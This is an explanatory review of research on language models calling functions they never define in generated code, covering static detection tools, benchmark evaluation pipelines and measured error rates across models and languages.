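They tested mypy and Pyright, giving both tools automatically generated type stubs, which are files that list a library's functions and their types. They also built their own checker, a formal grammar derived from the libraries' documentation, which accepts a library call only if the documentation lists it. As a baseline, they asked the language model o3-mini whether each program would run.

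The table gives the lowest and highest results across all models and benchmarks. Precision is the share of flagged programs that had an error. Recall is the share of faulty programs that the tool flagged.

| Tool | Precision, all errors | Recall, all errors | Recall, library hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 28–95% | 16–82% | 14–85% |
| mypy | 16–85% | 4–81% | 3–70% |
| Grammar | 19–61% | 4–22% | 6–20% |
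| o3-mini | 55–95% | 6–73% | 2–78% |

The ranges are wide because the benchmarks differ. On DS-1000, Pyright flagged 75% to 85% of the hallucinations by the three large models. On BigCodeBench it flagged at most 24% of theirs, and mypy flagged at most 10% for any model. Mypy's result may be partly due to the functions it skips, since BigCodeBench asks for complete functions, but that is a guess. The language model did best on the weakest code, which came from Gemma. On DS-1000 it caught 78% of Gemma's hallucinations and under 30% of those by the large models.

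Pyright's 85% is probably too high, because a program counts as detected if the tool flags anything in it, even something unrelated to the hallucination. Miranda-Pena and colleagues checked this by hand on 200 hallucinations per benchmark, taken from four of the models. On DS-1000, mypy or Pyright flagged 56.7% of them but correctly identified only 37.6%. On BigCodeBench the figures were 23.0% and 10.0%, and on ODEX 19.0% and 4.0%.

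### How much static analysis could ever catch

The researchers also judged whether even the best possible static tool could have caught the fault in each of the same 600 cases. They thought this possible for 77.0% of the cases on DS-1000, 70.5% on ODEX and 48.5% on BigCodeBench. Two people independently labelled a third of the sample and agreed well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the percentages are still informed opinions about tools that nobody has built.

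Much of what lies above the ceiling has little to do with invented functions:

- Some programs fail because of the data they receive. A column may mix numbers and text, for example, and the code alone doesn't reveal this.
- Some task descriptions are ambiguous. In BigCodeBench, a model may read the word "dataset" as a pandas table when the tests pass in a NumPy array. The code then raises an AttributeError or a TypeError and counts as a hallucination. Unclear input or output accounted for 1.1% of the sample on DS-1000, but 36.9% on ODEX and 34.1% on BigCodeBench.
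- Some errors come from the tests. Between 2.8% and 6.5% of the cases failed while the test was still setting up its data. Other tests accept only one of several valid ways to do something, such as setting the title of a plot.

So the low figure for BigCodeBench is partly due to the benchmark itself. The ceiling also does not apply to plain phantom calls, because the sample contained no NameErrors.

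Current tools catch fewer hallucinations than static analysis could, mostly because they don't track types well enough. In pandas, averaging one column of a table gives a different type of object from averaging two, so whether a later method call is valid can depend on how many columns the program selected earlier. Current tools also fail to track types inside small functions that the program passes to `map` or `apply`. The researchers argue that handling both cases better would catch many more hallucinations in data science code.

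A plain undefined function is much easier to catch than a nonexistent library method. The tool needs only the file, a fixed list of built-ins and the rules of scope. To check a library method, it needs the object's type and a complete, correct list of what the right version of the library contains. One of the study's examples of an imagined feature, `tf.Session()`, was standard in TensorFlow 1 but is missing from TensorFlow 2, so whether the call is a hallucination depends on which version the user has installed.

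Documentation and stubs also have gaps. The grammar rejected the valid `tf.int32` because its source documentation did not list it. The grammar also accepted an invented argument, `punctuation_pattern`, because the program had imported the class `CountVectorizer` directly and the grammar only recognises calls that start with the library's name.

### When the warnings go back to a model

Detection would be more useful if the warnings helped a model repair the code. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked o3-mini to fix the programs that had failed, with output from mypy or Pyright or without any tool output.

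Repair generally helped, but adding Pyright's warnings contributed almost nothing. When o3-mini repaired GPT-4's programs on DS-1000, the share that ran without an error rose from 76.8% to 85.3% without the warnings and to 82.1% with them. The share of correct programs rose from 47.7% to 49.3% without the warnings and to 48.7% with them. Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, repair with the warnings produced more correct programs than repair without them in two, the same number in two, and fewer in 14.

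A possible explanation is that o3-mini changed only the programs the tool flagged. On BigCodeBench, where mypy flagged little, the results with mypy are nearly the same as with no repair. If so, the experiment mostly reflects how many faults the tools missed rather than how useful a correct warning is.

The researchers also calculated what share of the errors remaining after repair were library hallucinations. This share fell sharply on DS-1000, stayed mostly about the same on BigCodeBench, and rose for the small models on ODEX, from 24.0% to almost 49% for Granite. They take this as a sign that hallucinations are hard to repair. That may be true, but the share also rises if o3-mini fixes the other errors more often.

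These results provide little evidence about plain phantom calls, where the warning gives the exact name and line and the repair is to write or import one function.

### Detectors built from other models

A language model can also check code without running it, as o3-mini did above. Abbassi and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on 3,226 short programs generated by two versions of CodeLlama, and included each problem's tests in the prompt. Of the programs GPT-4o-mini flagged as wrong, 88% were wrong, but it flagged only 40% of all the wrong programs and missed even some syntax errors.

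*CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025) looks for hallucinations using the internal activity of a classifier instead of a model's answers. The researchers collected 15,000 solutions to 500 programming exercises from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators found hallucinations in 6,683 of the solutions and marked the lines. The researchers then trained small code models, such as GraphCodeBERT, to classify a program as hallucinated or not. Because the method uses the classifier's internal activity, it also works on code from a model whose internals are secret.

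Each layer of the classifier turns the program into long lists of numbers. A second, smaller network, called a probe, tries to rebuild the program's syntax tree from these numbers. CoHalLo assumes that training has strengthened the information relevant to hallucinations and weakened the rest, so that the parts the probe can still rebuild are the suspicious ones. Each rebuilt part that also appears in the real syntax tree adds one point to its tokens, or 1.5 points if it is an `if`, a loop or an error handler. CoHalLo then ranks the lines by their total points.

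With GraphCodeBERT, the top-ranked line contained a hallucination in 42.5% of cases, and at least one of the top ten lines did in 83.3%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because solutions to such exercises are often only a few dozen lines long.

CoHalLo adds little for a plain phantom call, because the name check already finds the exact line and name, needs no training, and goes wrong only in the known situations above. CoHalLo ranks every line by suspicion and can be wrong about any of them. It could be useful for faults that involve no missing name, such as a loop that stops one step too early, which Jia and colleagues also count as hallucinations. It might also help with invented methods on objects of unknown type, which the name check cannot detect, but their results do not separate these from other faults.

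## Finding missing functions by compiling and running the code

Most evaluations of generated code run each program on test inputs and count how many programs pass. A phantom call that crashes a test lowers this count, but so does any other mistake that makes a test fail. To find the phantom calls, an evaluator has to sort the errors that the failed programs raised.

### From a pass rate to a list of errors

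In HumanEval, the benchmark from the Codex paper, the model receives the start of a Python file, which ends with the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest. The test software then joins the prompt, the model's code and the benchmark's tests (7.7 per problem on average) into one program and runs it. An answer counts as correct only if it passes every test.

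Chen and colleagues score models by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a problem is correct. They generate *n* answers per problem, count the *c* correct ones, and average this quantity over all problems:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn at random are all wrong. With ten answers to a problem, three of them correct, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%. These scores would be the same whether the other seven answers all called missing functions or all returned slightly wrong numbers.

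The testing software usually produces more information than the score includes. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, publishes an adaptation of OpenAI's test runner. It runs each program in a separate process with a time limit and stores "passed", "timed out" or "failed:" followed by Python's error message. It does not store the type of error, but for a phantom call the message is enough because it names the missing function, as in "failed: name 'quicksort' is not defined". When a program runs but simply fails a test, there is no error message, so nothing follows the colon.

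From such records, an evaluator can recover phantom calls in four steps:

1. Keep the failures whose message says that a name is not defined, and note the name.
2. Find the line that failed. If it is in the tests, the program lacks the main function or gave it another name.
3. If the line is in the program, check how it uses the name. In `quicksort(bucket)` the program calls it. In `functools.reduce(...)` the missing name is a module, so the likely fault is a forgotten import.
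4. For the calls that remain, search the model's original output for a definition, including one under a similar name, and search the standard library for a function with that name. If neither search finds anything, the model probably never wrote the helper.

Step 2 needs a traceback, which the Hugging Face runner doesn't keep, so the evaluator would have to run those programs again.

Java makes this easier because its compiler also reports whether the missing symbol is a method or a variable. Broader error labels are less useful. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) submitted generated programs to LeetCode and recorded verdicts such as Wrong Answer, Compile Error and Runtime Error, but the same phantom call would be a compile error in Java and a runtime error in Python. *Kotlin ML Pack* (2024) recommends reporting the rate of syntax errors next to the pass rate, but phantom calls are grammatically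 correct, so they would not count as syntax errors.

These records also show only the first error in each program. If a program has an unclosed bracket and a phantom call, Python reports only the bracket. If the program gives a wrong answer on one test, the run ends before a later test can reach the call.

### Tests that pass anyway

A program can pass all its tests and still contain a phantom call, as the bucket sort would if no test list put two numbers in the same bucket. A coverage tool, which records the lines that the tests execute, would show that the line with the call never ran. But coverage does not help if a broad exception handler surrounds the call, as in this made-up function, which turns a price into a number but relies on a missing `remove_commas`:

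```
 1  def parse_price(text):
 2      try:
 3          if "," in text:
 4              text = remove_commas(text)
 5          return float(text)
 6      except Exception:
 7          return None
 8
 9  assert parse_price("5") == 5.0
10  assert parse_price("12,x") is None
```

The test on line 10 checks that the function returns `None` for a malformed price. When the call reaches line 4, Python raises a NameError, and the handler catches it and returns `None`, so the test passes. The other test also passes, and together they run every line of the function, so the coverage tool reports 100% even though the function returns `None` for every price with a comma.

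A test that expects 1250.0 for "1,250" would fail, but with an AssertionError, which Python raises when a test's condition is false. The evaluator would then record an ordinary wrong answer. The name check from the previous section would still find the missing function.

Running more tests makes it more likely that one of them will execute the faulty line. EvalPlus, an evaluation framework, offers a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests. In its example output, GPT-4's score falls from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.8% on the larger set. The additional failures could have any cause, and nobody has counted how many come from phantom calls.

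### 2,916 NameErrors

The most detailed attempt to explain recorded errors on HumanEval is *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, by Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024). They ran GPT-3.5-turbo and 13 open models on the benchmark ten times each. The open models had 1.3 to 34 billion parameters and came from the CodeLlama, WizardCoder, Phind, CodeTulu and Phi families. All 14 are far behind the models of late 2026.

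Each of the 12,837 failed programs had one recorded error. Of these errors, 8,171 (63.64%) were AssertionErrors, mostly wrong answers. NameErrors came second with 2,916 (22.71%), and syntax errors accounted for another 5.76%. The models wrote 22,960 programs in total, so about 12.7% of all programs ended in a NameError.

Wen and colleagues name three causes of NameErrors:

- **Misremembered name.** The model defines a function but calls it by another name. In one program, `intersection` calls `isPrime`, while the function further down is called `is_prime`.
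- **Missing content.** The model writes nothing, so the tests call a main function that does not exist.
- **Missing import.** The model uses a module or a library function without importing it. One program calls `functools.reduce` but never imports `functools`.

They don't report how many errors each cause produced, and they have no category for a helper that the model called but never wrote, as in Copilot's bucket sort. The call to `isPrime` is, strictly speaking, a phantom call because the program has no function of that name, but the program already contains the code the call needs.

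The researchers' repair tool, LlmFix, follows fixed rules and uses no language model. It first corrects the indentation and deletes tests and input prompts that the code-generating model added. If the program doesn't compile, LlmFix removes functions from the end until it does. If the program then raises a NameError, LlmFix looks up the name in a small database of common modules and their contents, and adds the import if it finds a match.

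LlmFix reduced NameErrors on HumanEval by 90.26% on average. Its rules can't write a missing function, so most of these errors were probably missing imports. Calls to undefined helpers would then mostly be among the remaining tenth, along with misremembered names and empty answers. This limit is rough because LlmFix's database includes functions as well as modules. If a model called `gcd` and had meant to define it, LlmFix could import Python's own version, and the error would look like a forgotten import.

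Of the 12,837 faulty programs, LlmFix repaired 2,191, or 17.07%. The next best method, LDB, repaired 15.67% by giving a language model information about how the program ran. LlmFix's lead is 1.4 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a relative improvement of 8.9%. LlmFix and LDB together repaired 24.91%. Five older repair tools that use no language model each repaired less than 1%.

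| Average over 14 models | Without LlmFix | With LlmFix | Fall in NameErrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on HumanEval | 44.1% | 53.6% | 90.26% |
| Correct on MBPP | 49.4% | 54.8% | 91.47% |

Adding LlmFix's rule for missing imports to its other rules raised GPT-3.5-turbo's HumanEval score by almost ten points, from 62.80% to 72.62%. On MBPP, the same rule added only about one point.

Removing a NameError often revealed another fault. LlmFix cut NameErrors by 90% and nearly eliminated syntax errors, which would correspond to about 3,400 of the original errors, but it repaired only 2,191 programs.

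### When the tests call a name the model didn't use

A model can also write a complete, working program and still get a NameError because its main function has the wrong name. In an example from *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024), the tests call `all_prefixes_for_list`, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B named the function `all_prefixes_of_strings`, even though the prompt gave the right name.

A missing-function error on MBPP can be the benchmark's fault, because its original prompts omit the function name that the tests call. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) added the name to each prompt and had a Qwen base model write 128 new answers per problem. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. A model can also change a name it has been given. *CRPE* (2025) reports that 30 of one model's 104 wrong answers on MBPP had the wrong function name, apparently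 because the model had replaced unconventional names with tidier ones.

None of these programs needs to contain a phantom call. The failing call is in the test code, which the model did not write.

### Helpers that the evaluation removes

The evaluation can also create a phantom call by ending generation before the model defines a function it has called. Models often continue after the function they were asked for, so evaluators use stop sequences, strings at which the software ends generation. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues stop at a new line that begins with `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`, because they say the model would otherwise write additional functions or statements.

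Suppose the bucket sort were a HumanEval problem. The prompt would end with the description of `bucket_sort`, so the model would have to write the body of that function next. It could call `quicksort` on line 8, finish the function and start a new line with `def quicksort`. The software would then stop the model and discard the new line. The tests would run a program that calls `quicksort` but doesn't define it.

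This would happen to every new helper that the model tried to define after the main function, and the prompt doesn't let it define one before. The model can avoid the problem only by defining the helper inside the main function, where the indentation keeps `def` away from the start of the line. Copilot's rule against helper functions has much the same effect, except that here it lowers the model's score. We can't tell what happened from the saved output, because generation stopped before the model could write the helper's name.

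Some later evaluations kept similar rules. BigCode, an open research project on code models, advised a user to keep only the first function in the output. A 2025 Northeastern University assignment, *Programming Capabilities*, still tells students to cut HumanEval answers at a new `def`. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) had already changed the stop sequences to allow several functions. After each function ends, its script checks the next line, keeps it if it starts another function, and otherwise cuts the rest.

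Keeping only the first function can also remove the main one. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the model wrote `is_prime` first and then `prime_fib`, which uses it. The rule would delete `prime_fib`, the function that the tests call. LlmFix avoids this by removing unfinished functions from the end. But if the output limit cuts off `quicksort` halfway, LlmFix deletes the fragment so that the program compiles, which turns a syntax error into a phantom call.

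### What clean-up scripts keep

EvalPlus has a clean-up tool, `evalplus.sanitize`, for answers that mix code with explanations or end in unfinished code. An adaptation of its script by the developer didi (2024) shows how such a tool can keep helpers:

1. Find the longest run of lines that Python can parse.
2. Collect the imports, classes, functions and assignments at the top level of that code.
3. Start from the main function and collect every name it mentions, then every name that those definitions mention, and so on.
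4. Keep the imports and the definitions reached in step 3, and delete everything else.

Under these rules, the script would keep a `quicksort` function whether it came before or after `bucket_sort`, but step 2 ignores any function without a `return` statement. If `quicksort` sorted the bucket in place and had no `return`, the script would delete the function but keep the call, and a correct program would fail with a NameError. The script would also delete a top-level helper with a decorator such as `@cache`, which stores earlier results, because the parser puts decorated functions in a separate category that the script doesn't collect. The adaptation dates from July 2024, and EvalPlus may handle these cases differently now.

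EvalPlus also provides `evalplus.syncheck`, which checks whether the code is valid before and after the clean-up. This check can easily miss a lost helper function, because Python raises no error when it compiles a program with a phantom call.

Clean-up could even remove code that the benchmark supplied. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), four HumanEval prompts include a finished helper function that the solution can call. A script that kept only the main function would delete the helper, and an answer that called it would fail with a NameError.

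### Current test software

Evaluations in 2026 still differ in how they extract code from a model's output. *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) joins the prompt and the output, then uses the syntax tree to extract the function. This keeps a helper only if the extraction also follows the function's calls. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses the model's whole output and removes unsupported characters before the tests. Other scripts take only the first code block in a chat answer, so they would lose a helper that the model put in a second block.

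Choices in how code is generated or cleaned up can change a model's score substantially. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reports that Dream-7B scored 44.5% on HumanEval when tested with the researchers' own software, while the model's developers had reported 57.9%. The paper attributes the gap to differences in these choices, though not to missing helper functions in particular.

Running the benchmark's own solutions through the same software is a sensible precaution. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* did this with 421 reference solutions, which all passed, and confirmed that deliberately bad programs failed. If the solutions also go through the clean-up step, and some of them use helper functions, this test can expose a script that deletes helpers.

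By October 2026, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) had described the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP as useful only for comparison with earlier work. Stop sequences therefore matter most for interpreting older results, but newer evaluations have similar problems. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), GPT-6 Luna appeared to do 30 percentage points worse on coding tasks when the simulated user asked for detailed, typed code. The grading software had raised exceptions, not necessarily NameErrors, before any test ran. Correcting the software restored 29 passes and reduced the gap to one percentage point.

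### Are invented names the least dangerous mistakes?

Software developer Simon Willison thinks people worry too much about invented names. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), he argues that a nonexistent method becomes obvious the moment someone runs the code. The programmer can then fix it or give the error message back to the model, and a coding agent can run the code and fix the error by itself. Mistakes that produce no error are more dangerous, because a person has to notice that the result is wrong.

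In Java or Rust, compiling the code catches plain calls to missing functions, so the programmer doesn't have to run the program. In Python, running the code reveals a missing function only if the run reaches the call. For example, a bucket sort that calls a missing function only when two numbers land in the same bucket could run many times on short lists before reaching that call.

Willison does not recommend relying on one successful run. In the same post, he calls manual testing essential and mentions regretting having assumed that code worked when it was in "some branch condition that rarely gets hit". That advice applies to the bucket sort's missing `quicksort`, but it also means the error is not always immediately obvious.

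Phantom calls are usually easier to detect than some other mistakes. If `parse_price` called a helper that was defined but replaced the comma with a decimal point, "1,250" would become 1.25. The line would run without an error, and no linter would flag it. A phantom call usually stops the program with a message that names the missing function, and a name check can find it before the program runs.

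The exception handler in `parse_price` removes most of this advantage because it turns the NameError into a missing price, which the rest of the program may treat as a normal result. Running the code can also miss an invented package, because an attacker can publish a package under that name, and the code may then run without error.

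## How often models call functions they never define

Few studies count phantom calls separately, and the ones that come close divide by different totals. A rate can be a share of the programs a model wrote, the function calls in those programs, or the errors an evaluator recorded. For the same set of programs, one of these rates can be forty times another.

### Three rates from one set of programs

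Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs with 20 function calls each. Forty of the programs contain phantom calls, 60 in total. An evaluator tests all 1,000 programs and records one error for each of the 250 that fail. Thirty of these errors come from phantom calls. The other ten programs with phantom calls pass because no test reaches those calls.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs with a phantom call | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
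| Share of calls that are phantom calls | 60 of 20,000 | 0.3% |
| Share of recorded errors due to phantom calls | 30 of 250 | 12% |

Now suppose a better model makes the same phantom calls but fewer other mistakes, so that only 100 programs fail. Phantom calls would then cause 30% of its errors instead of 12%, although they are as common as before. Their share of errors can therefore rise just because the model makes fewer mistakes of other kinds.

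NameErrors made up 22.71% of the errors that Wen and colleagues recorded on HumanEval, but only about 12.7% of the programs crashed with one.

For someone who uses generated code, the share of programs that contain a phantom call is usually the most helpful figure. The share of calls that are phantom would be fairer for comparing a model that writes long programs with one that writes short ones, because a long program has more chances to include one. None of the studies below reports the share of calls.

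### A million function bodies per model

By far the largest of these counts comes from Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*. (Ding also led the 2024 experiment on truncated training files.) They wanted to test models on ordinary software instead of exercises, but installing and running thousands of different projects would have cost too much. So they checked the code without running it:

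1. They collected Python files from public GitHub projects created between April and August 2022. The models' training data ended in October 2021, so the models could not have memorised these files.
2. In each file, they picked a random function that had a docstring, a description at the start of its body. They kept everything from the top of the file to the end of the docstring as the context, and removed the rest of the function and of the file. This gave them 100,000 problems.
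3. A model wrote the missing function body ten times, with at most 256 tokens each time. That made one million completions for each model and setting.
4. They ran Pyflakes on the context alone, and again on the context plus the completion. If a warning appeared only in the second run, they attributed it to the model.

The researchers tested four sizes of CodeGen, an open model family that is now very old. They also varied the temperature of the 2-billion-parameter model. A higher temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often.

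| CodeGen model | Temperature | Completions with an undefined name | HumanEval answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 0.4 | 4.47% | 12.62% |
| 2 billion | 0.4 | 4.36% | 23.72% |
| 6 billion | 0.4 | 4.37% | 26.46% |
| 16 billion | 0.4 | 4.32% | 31.83% |
| 2 billion | 0.2 | 4.21% | 25.06% |
| 2 billion | 0.6 | 4.71% | 21.28% |
| 2 billion | 0.8 | 5.38% | 17.56% |

Undefined names were the most common fault that Pyflakes found. Variables that the code sets but never uses were second, at around 2%. They do not stop a program from running.

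Higher temperatures produce more undefined names because they make the choice of tokens less predictable. More surprisingly, the largest model left names undefined almost as often as the smallest, although it solved two and a half times as many HumanEval problems.

Ding and colleagues separated the undefined names into variables and functions. Larger models left fewer variables undefined but more functions, so the overall rate of undefined names changed little. They report only the direction of these trends in the text, so the share of completions with an undefined function is unknown, but it can't exceed the 4% to 5% for all undefined names.

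Perhaps better models call more functions that don't exist because larger models divide a task into helper functions more often, as experienced programmers do, and the study counted each planned helper as a fault.

### Why the design overstates the problem

Ding and colleagues kept only one function from each completion, so a model had no chance to define a helper after calling it, as with HumanEval's stop sequences. They acknowledge this and add that, by contrast, using a variable before setting it is usually a mistake.

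One of the paper's own examples shows the problem. The model was given the start of a small factorial calculator and had to write the body of its `main` function. It wrote code that reads a number and prints `factorial(num)`. Nothing above `main` defines `factorial`, so Pyflakes reported an undefined name. But many programmers put `main` first and define the functions it uses below it, so a person could have written the same line.

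The design also removed any helpers that the original author had defined further down the file. If the model called one of them by its correct name, the call would have worked in the real file, but the study would have counted it as undefined.

The study's figures allow a rough check of how much this matters. At temperature 0.4, 4.364% of the 2-billion-parameter model's completions had an undefined name. For 25.99% of these, the context written by a human also had one. When the context had one, the completion had one 26.33% of the time. From these numbers we can work out how common undefined names were in the contexts:

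4.364% × 25.99% ÷ 26.33% ≈ 4.3%

(This assumes that all three figures come from the same temperature setting, which the study does not state.)

The human code, cut off at the same point, had undefined names about as often as the model's code. The contexts were often longer than the completions, so the model's rate per line was probably higher. Most published files presumably work, so many of the human "errors" must have been names defined in the discarded part of the file. Some of the model's undefined functions are probably harmless for the same reason.

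### Faulty contexts and faulty completions

The rate of undefined names in completions was 7.8 times as high when the context already contained one (26.33% compared with about 3.4%). Ding and colleagues suggest that the model may have imitated the fault. The Codex experiment supports this idea, because the model's code got worse when the researchers deliberately added faults to the example solutions.

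Here, though, nobody changed the contexts, and the files may have differed in other ways. If a programmer defines all helpers at the bottom of a file, the functions near the top will call helpers that aren't defined yet, and a model that follows this layout will do the same. Another program might also supply the names, as in the script that confused Pylint in an earlier section. Either would produce the correlation even if the model weren't imitating mistakes. A better test would remove a definition from a context and compare the completions before and after.

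Whatever the cause, it can't explain most cases. About 74% of the completions with an undefined name followed a context that had none.

### What the count leaves out

The study also misses some phantom calls, because Pyflakes doesn't check calls made through an object, such as `self.sort_bucket(items)`. Much of the code in real projects consists of methods that call other methods this way, so a model could call many undefined methods without raising the count.

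Between 7% and 9% of the completions could not be parsed, nearly always because they hit the 256-token limit, so any phantom calls in them were not counted. These were the longest completions, and they may have needed helper functions more than the others.

The selection of functions also matters. Each function had a docstring, an original body shorter than 256 tokens and a context of 64 to 768 tokens. These criteria exclude functions deep inside long files, where a model has more existing helpers to keep track of.

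So the figure of 4% to 5% is too high in some ways and too low in others. It is best read as how often an old model, writing one function at a time, used a plain name that no earlier code had defined, not as an estimate of how many finished programs would crash.

### Complete Python programs

A model that writes a whole program can define its own helper functions. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, asked seven models for self-contained Python scripts and sorted the failures by cause. The 1,164 problems came from HumanEval+, MBPP+ (a version of MBPP with more tests) and APPS+ (a set of mostly harder problems from programming websites).

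The researchers also built a fourth test from 140 functions in GitHub projects created in 2024. They wrote new descriptions for these functions and an average of 4.9 tests for each.

A script first sorted the failures into syntax errors, runtime errors and wrong results. Then 22 people with a background in software engineering assigned more specific causes, and at least two people checked each label. One cause, "Definition Missing", covers programs that use a variable or a function without defining it. Missing imports have their own category, so this label is closer to phantom calls than a count of NameErrors is. But the researchers' printed example is a variable. The program computes a remainder with `MOD`, a constant that contest programmers often define at the top of a file, but never gives it a value.

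The table shows the share of all tasks, including those the model solved, on which the program failed because of a missing definition.

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | APPS+ | GitHub functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
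| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

Across all seven models, this comes to about 1.1% of the programs for the three benchmarks and 2.9% of those for the GitHub functions. The category also includes variables, so phantom calls must be recorded as the cause less often than that.

Individual figures in the table can mislead because they are based on very few programs. GPT-3.5's 5.5% on HumanEval+ represents nine programs. Claude 3 solved more of the GitHub functions than any other model but also had the highest rate of missing definitions there, at 11 of 140 programs. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 4% to 14%, compared with about 0.4% to 5% for GPT-4, so even this large difference is less certain than it looks.

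The figures leave out phantom calls that no test reached, because the researchers labelled only programs that failed. They also leave out phantom calls that came after another mistake, because the researchers labelled each program only by its first mistake.

The GitHub functions are also less realistic than they sound, because the researchers excluded every function that depended on private code elsewhere in its project. That was sensible for a test that has to run each function separately, but it removed the cases where a model has to guess the names of functions it can't see.

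Dou and colleagues' rates are lower than the 4% to 5% for CodeGen, as one would expect if models would have defined many of the missing helpers later, given the chance. But Dou and colleagues also used better models, counted missing imports separately and included only failures, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

### What Pylint found in ChatGPT's programs

In *Unmasking the giant*, Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023) ran Pylint on all 2,792 Python programs they collected, whether or not the programs worked. They got the programs by pasting LeetCode problems into ChatGPT by hand, half using GPT-3.5 and half using GPT-4. For almost half of the programs, they left out the problem's examples and constraints to test whether ChatGPT had memorised the solutions.

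Pylint reported just over 300 errors in these programs, compared with more than 15,000 style violations. For both models, over 80% of the errors were `undefined-variable`, which Pylint also reports for missing functions and modules.

The 80% share of errors amounts to roughly 9 to 11 messages per 100 programs. The share of programs affected is probably lower, since one program can receive several messages.

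Some of these messages may also be false alarms. LeetCode automatically supplies Python programs with certain names, such as `List` for type annotations and `TreeNode` for tree problems. A program that relies on them runs on LeetCode, but Pylint checks only the program's own text and reports them as undefined. Arefin and colleagues do not break the messages down by name, so the number of false alarms is unclear.

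### Missing functions in C, C++, Java and Rust

A compiler finds a missing function even if no test would reach it, so compiled languages are a good place to count calls to undefined functions. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) did this in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysing 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, 52,669 of which had compile errors.

The 1,651 contest-style problems and most of the programs came from *PROBE* (2026), an earlier benchmark by the same three researchers. Seven models wrote five solutions to each problem in each of the four languages. The researchers then repeated this with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers.

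GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors using the code and the compiler's message. One category, "Use an undeclared function", covers calls to functions that the program neither declares nor defines, which is nearly the definition of a phantom call. Calling a library function without importing the library and calling a function before declaring it are similar faults, but each has its own category.

The next table covers the ordinary prompt, without chain of thought. The percentages in brackets are shares of the compile errors in that language. The last column gives the function counts as a share of all programs, assuming that the counts cover only first attempts. There were 57,785 first attempts in each language, because seven models each wrote five solutions to 1,651 problems.

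| Language | Undeclared functions | Undeclared variables | Missing imports | Programs with an undeclared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1,150 (16.8%) | 713 (10.4%) | 2,432 (35.5%) | 2.0% |
| C++ | 454 (6.8%) | 410 (6.1%) | 3,795 (56.6%) | 0.8% |
| Rust | 177 (1.4%) | 490 (3.8%) | 2,656 (20.5%) | 0.3% |
| Java | 64 (1.8%) | 566 (15.7%) | 292 (8.1%) | 0.1% |

Rust and Java again show why the denominator matters. Undeclared functions are a smaller share of the errors in Rust than in Java, even though Rust had almost three times as many of them. The share is smaller because the models made far more errors of other kinds in Rust, mostly with types and memory ownership rules.

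C stands out by either measure. Nogueira and colleagues do not explain this, but C's small standard library is a plausible reason. C++ provides functions such as `max` and `sort` that C programmers often have to write themselves. A model trained on a lot of C++ might call `max` in a C program without defining it.

Java's figure may be low partly because of how the errors were categorized. All Java functions belong to classes, and a call to a method that an object doesn't have would fall under "No attribute", which accounted for another 179 errors. That category also includes missing fields, so adding all of it would overcount calls to undefined functions.

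In the researchers' table, undeclared functions account for 5.9% of errors on the easiest problems, then 6.8%, 5.4% and 5.9% as the problems get harder. These figures do not support the researchers' statement that the share grows with difficulty. The increase they quote, from 4.4% to 9.1%, is for undeclared variables.

### How reliable the labels are

Two experts checked the classifier by labelling 300 compile errors by hand, 75 in each language. GPT-4.1-mini assigned exactly the same set of labels as the experts in 84% to 91% of cases, depending on the language.

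Undeclared functions were rare in this sample, with 13 cases, ten of them in C. The model applied the label 12 times in C, nine of them correctly, and four times in C++, one of them correctly.

Nogueira and colleagues corrected their totals for such mistakes and report that no overall trend changed. For C, the correction reduces the 1,150 undeclared functions to about 960, so the original count is reasonably reliable. For C++, it would reduce 454 to about 114. One confirmed case is too few to base a correction on, but the original C++ count could be several times too high.

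### Differences between models

The researchers published results by model only for C++, so the doubts about the labels apply to all of these results. Each model wrote 8,255 C++ programs with the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Undeclared functions | Share of the model's compile errors | Undeclared variables | Programs with an undeclared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 2.9% | 1 | 0.04% |
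| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 1.9% | 3 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17 | 4.9% | 11 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70 | 5.8% | 100 | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 74 | 7.6% | 40 | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 80 | 7.9% | 95 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 199 | 8.0% | 160 | 2.4% |

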